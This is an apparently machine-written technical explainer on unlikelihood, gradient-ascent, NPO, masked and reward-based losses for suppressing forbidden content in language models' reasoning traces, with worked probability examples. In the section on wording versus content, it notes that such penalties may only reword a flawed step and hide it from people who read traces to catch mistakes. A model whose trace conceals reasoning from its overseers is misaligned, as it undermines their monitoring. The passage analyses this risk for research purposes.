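# Unlikelihood and negative-gradient losses for suppressing specific reasoning content in language models

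## Background: next-token training, reasoning traces and forbidden spans

Unlikelihood and negative-gradient losses are training objectives that lower the probability a language model gives to chosen pieces of text, whereas ordinary training makes the model more likely to produce text like its training data. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have applied these losses to that reasoning to remove things such as verbal tics, recurring mistakes or private facts. It is much easier to check that the words are gone than to check that the model has stopped reasoning in the same way.

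### From scores to text

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the text "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary reduced to four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which give probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. The software then draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats the process.

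The probabilities always add up to one, so lowering the probability of "all" raises the combined probability of the other words. Each token becomes part of the input for the tokens after it, so a sentence early in a text affects everything that follows.

Likelihood training sets the network's weights. At each position in a training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. If that token was "all" and the model assigned it a probability of .44, the loss is −log .44, or about 0.82. At a probability of .9, it would be about 0.11. Over billions of tokens, gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights a little to reduce the loss. The same weights produce every prediction, so an update for one sentence also shifts the probabilities in others.

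Next-token training does not distinguish text worth imitating from the other text in the dataset. Large web datasets contain phone numbers and email addresses, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, and filters do not always remove them. Later stages of training teach the model to follow instructions, to produce the answers people prefer and, through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, to reason in several steps.

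*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) defines a large reasoning model as one that emits an explicit intermediate segment, enclosed by special markers, before its final answer. The tokens between the markers are the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The model generates them like any other tokens, using logits and softmax, and they become part of the input for the answer. The trace can therefore influence the answer, but it is not guaranteed to record everything that did.

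### What people want out of the trace

The mildest complaint about reasoning traces is that models overuse words such as "wait". *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) quotes a solution in which OLMo-3, an open model, wrote "wait" 36 times, once in the sentence "Wait, 2 is 2/1." Such words often start another round of checking, and the repeated checks lengthen the trace. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes traces with thousands of redundant tokens, which make a model slow and expensive to use. The habit seems to be at least partly imitation. Kou and colleagues traced the word mostly to training data, such as other models' reasoning traces, and found that reinforcement learning could greatly improve accuracy in models that hardly ever wrote it.

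A flawed step is a more serious target. In *GRIT*, Cho, Bae and colleagues (2026) describe a model asked which industry has the highest representation in an infographic. It correctly answers "Health Care" after misreading the percentage for every industry on the chart, including Health Care. Standard reinforcement learning rewards the final answer and gives every token in the response the same credit, so it reinforces the misreadings too. Similar problems occur in mathematics. In *Negative Self-Distillation*, Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to move a model away from the way it reasons when prompted to be a "careless reasoner", for example one that jumps to conclusions. People who suppress flawed steps want better answers, and a tidier trace alone is of little use to them.

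Forbidden spans can also contain private facts. Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, cite privacy regulation and copyright lawsuits as reasons why a developer may have to remove particular training data from a finished model. With a reasoning model, removing the facts from the answer is not enough. A model asked about an author it was supposed to forget may give her nationality and the title of her book in its trace, then decline to answer.

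Two terms from machine unlearning, the research on removing facts from models, also apply to the other cases. The forget set holds the examples to suppress, and the retain set holds examples on which the model should behave as before. Yoon and colleagues built theirs from 200 invented authors with 20 questions each, and added a reasoning trace to every question. Because the authors are invented, the model can only have learned about them from the experimenters. *CiPO* (2026) includes a less artificial test, with 260 question-and-answer pairs on private information about real public figures, half to forget and half to retain.

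*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found that the reasoning traces of models acting as personal agents often repeat sensitive data about the user. An agent may need such data for its task and receive it in the prompt, so erasing a memorised fact from the weights would not help. The model instead has to stop copying the data into its trace.

### Penalties and their neighbours

In each of these cases, someone has to specify which tokens are forbidden. A forbidden token or span is a token or run of tokens whose probability the training is meant to lower.

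Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced unlikelihood training in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* to reduce dull and repetitive text, years before reasoning models. In the basic method, they listed "negative candidates" for each token position, such as words that had already appeared, and added a loss that falls as those candidates become less probable. They combined this with the ordinary likelihood loss on the correct next token.

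Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the usual loss on a whole text from the forget set, so that each update makes the text less likely. On its own, this method has no natural stopping point, and practitioners often add a retain term that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour on other text. Negative preference optimization is a gentler variant whose updates shrink as the text becomes less likely than it was under the original model.

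Most sentences in a forget set consist largely of words that nobody wants to forget. In "She was born in Addis Ababa", the first four words would appear in thousands of harmless biographies. Masked and gated penalties therefore control where one of the losses above applies. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) marks each token 1 or 0 and applies gradient ascent to those marked 1 and the few words around them. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, allow any weight between 0 and 1, aiming for high weights on tokens such as names and dates and low weights on function words and punctuation. The gate that Pei and colleagues use compares a token's probability under the plain question with its probability under the "careless" prompt. It penalises the token only if the careless prompt made it more likely, and in proportion to the difference.

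A zero in a mask can mean two things. In a masked penalty, it keeps the penalty from lowering a harmless token's probability, while in ordinary training, a zero on a forbidden span keeps the model from learning that span. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used the second kind of mask to train models from scratch with as little medical knowledge as possible. The medical tokens stayed in the input, where they could help predict later words, but predicting the medical tokens themselves contributed nothing to the update. The paper also tested replacing those tokens with a placeholder, which removes the content entirely but leaves gaps in the text. *Surprise Masking* (2026) applies the same kind of loss masking to private data.

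The weight on a span's ordinary loss determines how the span directly affects training. At +1 the model learns the span, at −1 training makes the span less likely, and at 0, as with a zero mask of that sort, the span has no direct effect. Cho and colleagues state that their mask for misread figures removes a token's contribution to the loss and applies no gradient in the opposite direction. If a misreading already has a high probability, the mask does not directly lower it. A zero mask therefore suits a fact the model has not yet seen, but suppressing one it has already memorised requires something stronger.

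Banning a word while the model generates text does not change the model's weights. Wang and colleagues collected words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", found the variants of each in the model's vocabulary, and set their logits to a large negative number at every step. In the four-word example, a ban on "all" would leave "the", "your" and "that" with probabilities of .59, .26 and .15, in the same proportions as before. A penalty in training does not guarantee that these proportions are preserved. However, anyone who runs the same weights without the ban gets the original model back.

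Lowering a reward does change the weights, but it targets specific words less precisely. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which the reward for a correct response fell as the number of trigger words like "wait" increased. The developers exempted tasks where such words belong, including mathematics in the model's thinking mode. Cho and colleagues describe a common method in which the model writes several responses to a question, and training compares the reward of each with the group's average. Training makes every token in a below-average response less likely, so a reduced reward can also produce a negative gradient. But the reduction does not single out the offending word, and if a response full of "wait" still beats the average, training reinforces the whole response, including that word.

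Methods also differ in whose text they penalise. On-policy training uses text the model has just produced, while off-policy training uses text from elsewhere or from an earlier version of the model. Pei and colleagues train on-policy. A fixed forget set is off-policy, and its traces may not resemble what the model would write unprompted. Welleck and colleagues' token-level loss applied only after text from the training corpus, whereas in use a model continues its own text, including its mistakes. They therefore added a second version that penalises repetitions in continuations written by the model.

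### Wording, content and behaviour

Suppose a shop raises a price of $80 by 25% and later cuts the new price by 25%. The price is now $75, because the cut applies to $100. A model asked for the final price writes this trace:

> The price goes up by 25% and then down by 25%. The two changes cancel out. So the final price is $80.

A developer marks the second sentence as forbidden and trains against it. Either of these would do the same work in the trace:

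> A rise and a fall of the same percentage bring the price back to where it began.

> Plus 25 and minus 25 make zero, so nothing has changed overall.

If "cancel out" disappears and one of the paraphrases takes its place, the training has suppressed only the wording. To suppress the content, it would have to remove the idea in every phrasing, including those missing from the forget set. Even then, the model could write "The price rises and later falls, so the final price is $80", which leaves out the mistaken reasoning but still gives the wrong answer. Only an answer of $75, along with correct answers to similar questions with other numbers, would show that the behaviour had changed.

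A penalty on the phrase can also penalize good reasoning. For example, it would apply to a trace that says "It looks as if the changes cancel out, but the cut applies to $100", even though that sentence makes the correction the developer wants.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the suppression. Suppressing "wait" saves no money if the model writes "hold on" just as often, even though the target looks like pure wording. The word is also an unreliable sign of checking, since Wang and colleagues report that models under their ban still reflect on their work. For private facts, the content matters, and Yoon and colleagues warn that after unlearning a model may go through the same reasoning in different words or a different order. For a flawed step, the aim is to change behaviour, and a penalty that changes only the wording could make matters worse, because people who read traces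 to catch mistakes would no longer see this one.

Penalties can also unintentionally damage a model's fluency and calibration. Fluency is the degree to which text reads as natural, grammatical language. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text. It is e raised to the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 10 amounts to an even choice among ten tokens. Perplexity takes little compute but misses many faults. Nguyen (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation*, gives the example of a chatbot that tells a customer the shop is open at the weekend and then that it is closed on Saturday, a contradiction that perplexity cannot capture. Calibration, which can worsen even when fluency does not, is the match between a model's stated or computed confidence and how often it is right. About 70% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence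 should be correct.

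## What each loss does to a single prediction

Suppose that in the trace about the shop's price, the model has written "The two changes" and gives the next token a probability of 0.60 for "cancel", 0.25 for "offset", 0.10 for "compound" and 0.05 for everything else, which the arithmetic below treats as one token. "Cancel" is the forbidden token. "Offset" makes the same mistake in a different word, and "compound" leads towards the right answer. All the losses in this section lower the probability of "cancel", but they differ in how strongly they do so at different probabilities. Much of the probability removed from "cancel" goes to "offset".

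A loss trains the network through its gradient on each logit, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that logit rises. Gradient descent lowers the logit when the gradient is positive and raises it when the gradient is negative. If p is the probability of the forbidden token and pᵢ is the probability of any other token i, then under softmax the derivative of p is p(1 − p) with respect to the forbidden logit and −p·pᵢ with respect to logit i. By the chain rule, each gradient below is one of these derivatives multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to p.

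The examples take steps of size 1 directly on the logits, while real training takes far smaller steps on the network's weights. The numbers therefore show the direction and relative strength of each loss's effect at one position, but not the outcome of a training run.

### Unlikelihood

At each position in a text, Welleck and colleagues minimise

−log p(correct next token) − α · Σ log(1 − p(c)), summed over every c in the candidate set.

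The first term is the ordinary likelihood loss, and α sets the strength of the penalty. "Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training" penalized every token in the preceding text except the correct next one, which discouraged repetition without human labelling. A developer who wants to remove a reasoning phrase has to supply the list of tokens to penalize.

For a single forbidden token with probability p, the penalty −log(1 − p) has derivative 1/(1 − p) with respect to p. Multiplying this by the softmax derivatives gives a gradient of p on the forbidden token's logit and −p·pᵢ/(1 − p) on the logit of every other token i. A gradient descent step of size 1 lowers the logit of "cancel" by 0.60 and raises "offset" by 0.375, "compound" by 0.15 and the rest by 0.075. The table shows the resulting probabilities, as well as those for gradient ascent and for a case where "cancel" is already rare.

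| | cancel | offset | compound | other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common forbidden token, before | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| after one unlikelihood step | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| after one ascent step | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Rare forbidden token, before | 0.010 | 0.619 | 0.248 | 0.124 |
| after one unlikelihood step | 0.010 | 0.620 | 0.247 | 0.123 |
| after one ascent step | 0.002 | 0.714 | 0.197 | 0.087 |

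The unlikelihood step lowers the probability of "cancel" by 0.22, and 78% of that (0.17) goes to its synonym "offset". Banning "cancel" during generation would have given "offset" its proportional share, 62.5% of the probability removed. The synonym gets more from the unlikelihood step because its logit rises the most. Before softmax rescales the probabilities, the step multiplies "offset" by e^0.375 and "compound" by only e^0.15. The combined probability of the two mistaken words falls only from 0.85 to 0.80.

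Adding the likelihood term helps if someone can name a better continuation. Suppose the training text continues with "compound". One step on the likelihood loss alone gives probabilities of 0.40 for "cancel", 0.24 for "offset" and 0.30 for "compound". With the penalty added at α = 1, these become 0.23, 0.35 and 0.36. The penalty lowers "cancel" much further but raises "offset", which likelihood training alone had slightly reduced. Welleck and colleagues' gradient analysis explains why. At α = 1, once the forbidden token's probability exceeds 0.5, the combined loss raises the logits of all the other tokens, including those that likelihood training would lower.

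Adding "offset" to the forbidden list alongside "cancel" can raise its probability if the loss sums a separate penalty for each token. Each forbidden token's logit falls by its own probability times (1 − the summed odds of the other forbidden tokens), where a token's odds are p/(1 − p). "Cancel" has odds of 1.5, so the factor for "offset" is −0.5 and its logit rises. After one step on both penalties, the probability of "offset" has risen from 0.25 to 0.33. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, identified that unlikelihood with several forbidden tokens may raise or lower the logit of any one of them. In this example, the loss begins to lower the logit of "offset" once the probability of "cancel" drops below 0.5. A penalty on the total probability of the forbidden tokens, −log(1 − 0.85) here, lowers both logits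 from the start. One step reduces their total probability from 0.85 to 0.68, compared with 0.80 under the separate penalties.

Jiang and colleagues' solution compares the logits of each forbidden token and the correct token, lowering the forbidden token's logit, raising the correct token's, and leaving all others unchanged. In their tests with a small GPT-2 model, repeated four-word sequences made up about 34% of the text after token-level unlikelihood training and 0.8% after training with their method. They also shortened the list of forbidden tokens to the last 60 tokens, so the new formula may not explain the whole difference. The method also needs a correct token to raise, which a flawed trace does not provide.

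### Gradient ascent and the odds

Gradient ascent on the usual loss minimises log p. The derivative of log p with respect to p is 1/p, so the gradient is 1 − p on the forbidden logit and −pᵢ on every other. Multiplying both by p/(1 − p), the odds of the forbidden token, gives the unlikelihood gradients. At a single prediction, the two methods therefore push the logits in the same direction and differ only in the size of the push.

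The two losses lower the logit equally at p = 0.5. In the example, the odds are 1.5, so unlikelihood is 1.5 times as strong as ascent. If the model gives a memorised word a probability of 0.99, unlikelihood lowers its logit by 0.99 and ascent by only 0.01, so ascent starts slowly on the tokens the model predicts most confidently. At a probability of 0.01, unlikelihood lowers the logit by 0.01 and ascent by 0.99.

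In the lower half of the table, the forbidden token "cancel" is already rare. Ascent lowers its probability from 0.010 to 0.002, a drop of less than one percentage point, but raises the probability of "offset", the most likely token, by more than nine points. Nearly all of that gain comes from "compound" and the other tokens. This shift of probability toward the most likely token is an example of the squeezing effect. An unlikelihood step on the same prediction changes almost nothing.

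The difference compounds over many steps. With two tokens in the vocabulary, each unlikelihood step lowers the forbidden logit relative to the other by 2p, and each ascent step lowers it by 2(1 − p). From a probability of 0.01, unlikelihood would take about 50 unit steps to halve the forbidden token's probability, while a single ascent step would cut it to about a seventh. Unlikelihood may therefore be too weak for a developer who needs a private fact to be practically unreachable, but a developer who wants a verbal tic to become uncommon has little reason to lower its probability below 0.01.

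The loss also has no lower bound under ascent, because log p falls without limit as p approaches zero. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) attributes ascent's tendency to ruin a model to this lack of a bound. The paper shows that in a simple linear classifier, the gradient from an example the model has already unlearned stays about the same size however many steps follow.

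### Weights that fade

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), started from a method that trains on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. They dropped the preferred response and kept the rest. Let r be the probability of the unwanted text divided by its probability under the original model. The NPO loss is

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive setting. Its gradient is the ascent gradient multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, the weight is 1 and NPO takes the same step as ascent. As the text becomes less likely than it was, the weight falls towards zero. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) points out that the loss cannot go below zero, and that software can get the same gradient by computing the weight at each step and treating it as a constant in front of log p.

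If "cancel" falls from 0.60 to 0.01 with β = 1, NPO's weight is 0.033 and its push on the token's logit is about 0.03, compared with 0.99 for ascent and 0.01 for unlikelihood. NPO and unlikelihood differ more on tokens that start with a low probability, because unlikelihood's push depends on the token's current probability, while NPO's depends on how far that probability has fallen. A token that the original model gave only 0.05 gets an initial push of 0.05 from unlikelihood but 0.95 from NPO.

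A small β removes most of the fading. With β = 1, the weight reaches one half when r falls to a third, but with β = 0.1, r has to fall to about 1/59,000. Zhang and colleagues proved that NPO becomes plain ascent as β approaches zero. They also proved that, for logistic regression on examples that barely overlap, NPO moves the model's weights away from the original much more slowly than ascent does. The distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under ascent, and to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

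Other methods weight each token separately. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes weighted gradient ascent, which multiplies each token's ascent gradient by a power of that token's probability, so tokens that are already unlikely no longer dominate the update. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested a cut-off that stops the ascent at a token once its probability falls below that of a uniformly random pick from the vocabulary. Plain ascent gave a better trade-off between lasting suppression and general performance than the cut-off did. But they alternated ascent with ordinary pretraining, which kept repairing the model's other predictions, so the result is weak evidence about ascent on a finished model.

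These weights describe the gradient, but the optimiser determines the final size of the step. AdamW, which Zhang and colleagues used, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been. They note that this makes it insensitive to the overall scale of the loss. If every token in a batch has the same small weight, AdamW largely restores the step size once its running estimate has adjusted. Fading works best when other terms in the loss, such as a retain term, keep the gradients large enough that the faded part stays small by comparison.

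The running estimates can also carry effects from one loss to another. Glarou and Jaggi found that when ascent on medical text and ordinary pretraining shared AdamW's running estimates, the loss on biology text rose by 14.13 in a 113-million-parameter model. With the same penalty formula but separate estimates, it rose by 0.75, at a similar general loss.

### Negative rewards

Reinforcement learning produces a related update by sampling. Suppose a model samples the next token and receives a reward of −1 if it is "cancel" and 0 otherwise. It samples "cancel" with probability p, and each time it does, the update is an ascent step on that token. On average, the forbidden logit therefore falls by p(1 − p) and every other logit rises by p·pᵢ. This average update equals the ascent update multiplied by p, or the unlikelihood update multiplied by 1 − p. It is also the weighted gradient ascent update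 with the power set to 1.

In the example, the logit of "cancel" falls by 0.24 on average. One step of that size would leave the probabilities at 0.51, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.06. The average fall is only about 0.01 when a token's probability is 0.99 or 0.01, so this update is strongest on tokens with intermediate probabilities.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive the same two expressions for wrong answers in mathematics and draw three advantages from them. First, when a wrong answer contains a token the model predicts with high confidence, such as a routine grammatical word, the update barely changes that token's probability. Second, the logits of the alternatives rise in proportion to their existing probabilities, so probability shifts to tokens that were already plausible. Third, the updates stop once the model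 no longer makes the mistake, because there is nothing left to penalise, whereas ascent on a fixed forget set continues.

The second advantage depends on which token is the next most likely after the suppressed one. It helps if the suppressed token is a wrong number and the next most likely is the right number, but if the next most likely is "offset", the same mechanism makes a paraphrase of the mistake more likely.

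*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) objects to the claim about confident tokens. It argues that the small updates to these tokens still penalise ordinary language without correcting the faulty step, which adds noise and may harm the model's writing. This is plausible because the small updates add up. A wrong answer with 1,000 tokens at probability 0.99 gets 1,000 pushes of 0.01, as much in total as 20 tokens at 0.5.

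Zhu and colleagues argue that their analysis carries over to PPO and GRPO, the two standard algorithms for this kind of training. The direction of the updates does carry over, but their size changes. Both algorithms divide a token's current probability by its probability when the model generated it. This cancels the factor p in an individual update, so a single sampled "cancel" lowers its logit by the full 1 − p. The factor p reappears only in the average over many samples, because a rare token is seldom sampled. A forbidden word with probability 0.01 therefore gets occasional large updates, not the steady small ones that p(1 − p) might suggest. Both algorithms limit these updates by clipping, which stops them once the token has lost a set fraction of its probability within a round of updates.

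GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For a one-token response and a large group, this changes the average push from p(1 − p) to its square root. At p = 0.01, the push is 0.10 instead of 0.01. In a group of eight, however, there is a 92% chance that no response contains the token, in which case the group provides no signal about it.

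### One word or the whole span

Most forbidden content takes more than one token. A loss can apply to each token separately or to the probability of the entire span, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The choice matters a great deal for unlikelihood but makes no difference for plain ascent, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

If a model gives each token in a 20-token span a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, it writes the whole span with probability 0.8^20, or about 0.0115. Unlikelihood on the span multiplies the ascent gradient by the span's odds, about 0.012, and lowers each token's logit by 0.002. Unlikelihood on each token multiplies the gradient by that token's odds, 4, and lowers each logit by 0.8, more than 300 times as much.

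A span penalty is also easy to satisfy. If the model learns to avoid a single word, so that the probability of one of the 20 tokens drops from 0.8 to 0.01, the span's probability falls to 0.00014 and the penalty nearly disappears, even if the other 19 tokens don't change. That might be what someone removing a verbatim copyrighted passage wants, but someone removing an idea would get the same sentence with one word changed. A reward of −1 for writing the complete span has nearly the same weakness, since its average weight is the span's probability, again about 0.012.

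Per-token penalties push down every token in the penalized text, including function words that the model needs elsewhere. They also distribute their force badly. Suppose that after "The two changes cancel" the model gives "out" a probability of 0.98. Unlikelihood pushes down "out" with a force of 0.98 and "cancel" with a force of 0.60, although the mistake was already complete when the model chose "cancel". The easiest way for the model to avoid the penalty on "out" is to write "cancel each other", which makes the same mistake. Ascent distributes its force better here, because it pushes down "out" with a force of only 0.02.

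NPO normally computes its weight from the probability of a whole response. If the probability of each token in a 20-token response falls from 0.8 to 0.7, r is 0.07 and, at β = 1, the weight has already dropped to 0.13. A weight computed separately for each token would still be 0.93. The penalty therefore fades sooner on longer responses, which may be why small values of β are useful for long texts. *CALIBURN* (2026) criticises NPO for giving every token in a response the same weight, and makes the same criticism of SimNPO, a variant that drops the original model from the formula and adjusts for length. In the example, SimNPO's weight at β = 1 falls only from 0.89 to 0.82, before the formula divides it by 20, the number of tokens. Its penalty therefore doesn't fade early, but names and commas still get the same weight.

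*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) tests the per-token version of NPO. It reports better forgetting with negligible damage at β = 1, but a risk of excessive unlearning at small β, where every token's weight stays close to 1. Multiplying the weight by the token's probability, as weighted gradient ascent does, made training steadier but forgetting weaker.

Narrower penalties can have drawbacks too, such as weaker suppression. Glarou and Jaggi compared gradient ascent on entire medical documents with ascent on only the tokens a classifier labelled medical. In their smallest model, whole-document ascent multiplied the amount of medical text needed to restore the lost ability by 3.05, relative to training on filtered data alone. Two token-level versions multiplied it by 2.43 and 2.94. The weaker of these also harmed biology the least, and labelling errors may explain some of its weakness.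 Medical knowledge may be spread across more of a document than its medical vocabulary, and the same could be true of a line of reasoning.

### Masks

A masked loss combines ordinary training and a penalty in the same text. Let m be 1 for each forbidden token and 0 for the others. Then the loss is the sum over all positions of

−(1 − m) · log p − α · m · log(1 − p),

where p is the probability of the token that actually appears there. Unmarked tokens become more likely and marked tokens less likely. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) uses a loss of this kind during pretraining, and also a version in which marked tokens contribute nothing. In both, the marked tokens remain in the input, and the model learns to predict the text that follows them.

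For toxic language that is the purpose, because the model should be able to respond sensibly to something it would never write. In a flawed reasoning trace it backfires. If a developer marks "The two changes cancel out" in the shop example, the next sentence, "So the final price is $80," is unmarked. The penalty makes the mistaken step less likely, but the likelihood term trains the model to conclude $80 after it.

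The words before a marked token can also cause a problem. If only "cancel" is marked, likelihood training makes the model more likely to write "The two changes", which brings it to the point where "cancel" or "offset" comes next. A developer can avoid both problems by using separate masks for the penalty and the likelihood term, and setting both to zero on text that should be neither penalized nor reinforced. This leaves the conclusion of a flawed trace out of the loss. The hard part is then deciding where the flaw starts and stops, which the choice of formula doesn't settle.

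### Gates and bounds

Pei and colleagues compute a gate G for each token instead of marking tokens by hand. G is the amount by which the "careless" prompt raises the token's probability, or zero if it does not. If the original model gives "cancel" a probability of 0.30 normally and 0.70 when prompted to act as a careless student, G is 0.40. Two frozen copies of the original model supply these probabilities, while the model in training generates the text.

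They could have multiplied the unlikelihood loss by G. Instead they first pass it through the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Setting x = −log(1 − p) makes e^−x equal to 1 − p, and the penalty becomes

G/(2 − p).

It runs from G/2 for a token with no probability to G for a certain one. It changes with p at the rate G/(2 − p)², so the gradient on the token's logit is

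G · p(1 − p)/(2 − p)².

The pull is zero at p = 0 and p = 1. Between them, its derivative is zero when 2 − 3p = 0, so the pull peaks at p = 2/3, where it equals G/8. The paper gives the peak as about 0.6, which makes little difference because the curve is nearly flat there. The next table compares the fall in the forbidden logit after one unit step.

| | p = 0.99 | p = 0.60 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
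| Unlikelihood | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| NPO (β = 1, original probability 0.99) | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Reward of −1, on average | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Bounded penalty, G = 1 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.0025 |

As p approaches 1, the unlikelihood loss −log(1 − p) grows without limit, but its gradient on the logits stays bounded. The derivative with respect to p grows as 1/(1 − p), and multiplying it by the softmax derivative p(1 − p) leaves p, which never exceeds 1. Pei and colleagues justify the sigmoid by arguing that plain unlikelihood causes both losses and gradients to explode on tokens the model gives high probability, such as punctuation. They are right about the loss, but their appendix derives the same bounded gradient, with the gate included, as G·p. Ordinary likelihood training produces an equally large gradient on a token the model gives low probability.

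The loss fails numerically if the software rounds p to exactly 1, because it then has to take the logarithm of zero. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, any probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1. Programmers can prevent this failure by computing the loss at higher precision or by keeping 1 − p above a small minimum, without changing the shape of the penalty.

The number of confident tokens is a better argument for the sigmoid. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 tokens in a trace each have a probability of 0.99. Likelihood training pushes each of their logits by 0.01, for a total of 8. Unlikelihood applied to all 800 would push each logit by 0.99, for a total of 792, mostly against spelling, grammar and punctuation. No single gradient explodes, but together they could do the damage that Pei and colleagues fear.

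Their gate already prevents most of this, at least early in training. G cannot exceed 1 − p, where p is the token's probability under the original model, because the careless prompt cannot raise a probability above 1. Training starts from the original model, so at first the gated pull without the sigmoid is at most p(1 − p), or 0.0099 for a comma with probability 0.99. The sigmoid becomes important later if the model assigns a token a much higher probability than the original did. It also reduces the penalty on every token to at most a quarter of what it would be with the gate alone.

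The full loss also includes an anchor term that should keep the model close to the original. A KL divergence over the whole vocabulary takes a lot of computation, so Pei and colleagues use only the token that the model sampled. If p₀ is that token's probability under the original model, the term is 0.01 · p₀ · log(p₀/p), and it raises the token's logit by 0.01 · p₀(1 − p). A full KL divergence would have zero gradient while the two models agree, but this version always raises the sampled token's logit. Early in training, it outweighs the penalty unless G exceeds a threshold between 0.01 and 0.04, depending on p. Tiny differences between the careless and plain prompts therefore do not suppress a token and may slightly reinforce it.

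Pei and colleagues also tried their loss as a negative reward. They computed its value for each sampled token, treated that value as a constant and used it to weight an ascent step. Ignoring the anchor, this lowers the forbidden logit by G(1 − p)/(2 − p) each time the token is sampled. At p = 0.01 the drop is about 0.5G, about 200 times that of the direct version. The penalty has the same value in both versions, but treating it as a constant keeps the update from shrinking at low probabilities, so a rare flawed step is still strongly penalized whenever the model writes it.

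## How a penalty spreads to other words and contexts in theory

A model uses the same weights for every prediction, so a training step that lowers the probability of "cancel" after "The two changes" also affects its predictions in other contexts. The size of the effect in another context depends on how similarly the network represents the two contexts. This is easiest to work out for a model in which only the output layer trains.

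### Similar contexts

The network turns a text into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and passes it to the output layer. For each token in the vocabulary, the output layer stores a list of the same length, called the token's output vector. A token's logit is the inner product of its output vector and the hidden state, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

A penalty in one context changes each output vector by some multiple of that context's hidden state, hᵤ. In another context with hidden state hₒ, every token's logit therefore changes by

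(hₒ · hᵤ) / (hᵤ · hᵤ)

times its change in the penalised context. If the hidden states have equal length, this fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

In the shop example, one unlikelihood step lowered the logit of "cancel" by 0.60 and raised that of "offset" by 0.375. The table shows the effect of the same step in two other contexts, assuming they start with the same probabilities.

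| | Change in logit of "cancel" | cancel | offset | compound | other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Penalised context | −0.60 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Similarity 0.9 | −0.54 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Similarity 0.1 | −0.06 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The penalty makes "cancel" less likely in similar contexts, including price problems outside the forget set. It also makes "offset" more likely in those contexts, because the two words compete for the same position.

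Similarity between contexts can also spread a penalty to places where a developer doesn't want it. In algebra, "The x terms on both sides" may rightly continue with "cancel". If that context has a similarity of 0.9 to the penalised one, a single step lowers the probability of "cancel" from 0.90 to 0.83, and the lost probability goes to unrelated words. Positive similarity seems to be common. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that over 99% of the inner products between hidden states from paired responses were positive in Llama-3-8B. The paired responses answered the same prompt, so the figure may be lower for unrelated topics.

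### A paraphrase with a different opening

Suppose the developer penalises every word of "The two changes cancel out". Just before that sentence, the model's next-word probabilities are 0.70 for "The", 0.15 for "So", 0.10 for "A" and 0.05 for "Plus". "A" begins the paraphrase "A rise and a fall of the same percentage bring the price back to where it began", and "Plus" begins "Plus 25 and minus 25 make zero". "So" begins a sentence that skips the mistaken step and gives the wrong price of $80.

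One unlikelihood step changes these probabilities to 0.47, 0.29, 0.17 and 0.08. All the openings compete in the same context, so every alternative to "The" gains probability, and the most likely one gains the most. Once the model has written "A", few of the words that follow are on the forbidden list, so the output-layer update should do little to lower their probabilities. With fixed hidden states, the theory therefore predicts that a paraphrase with a different opening becomes more likely. A paraphrase that reuses the forbidden words, such as "Those changes cancel each other", should become less likely, as should a correct sentence that begins with "The".

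*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* gives an example consistent with the theory. A small Llama model had learned that an invented author "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After NPO, the probability of that answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still answered "She mainly writes in English." One chosen example cannot establish the mechanism, but it led to a remedy that follows from the theory. The remedy penalises the model's own most likely outputs along with the original target, either token by token or as whole sampled responses.

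A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), argues that complete suppression necessarily moves some probability to text with an equivalent meaning. Softmax does force the removed probability to go elsewhere, but how much reaches equivalent text depends on what else the model was likely to write. In the shop example, some goes to "compound", which leads to the right answer.

### From one layer to the whole network

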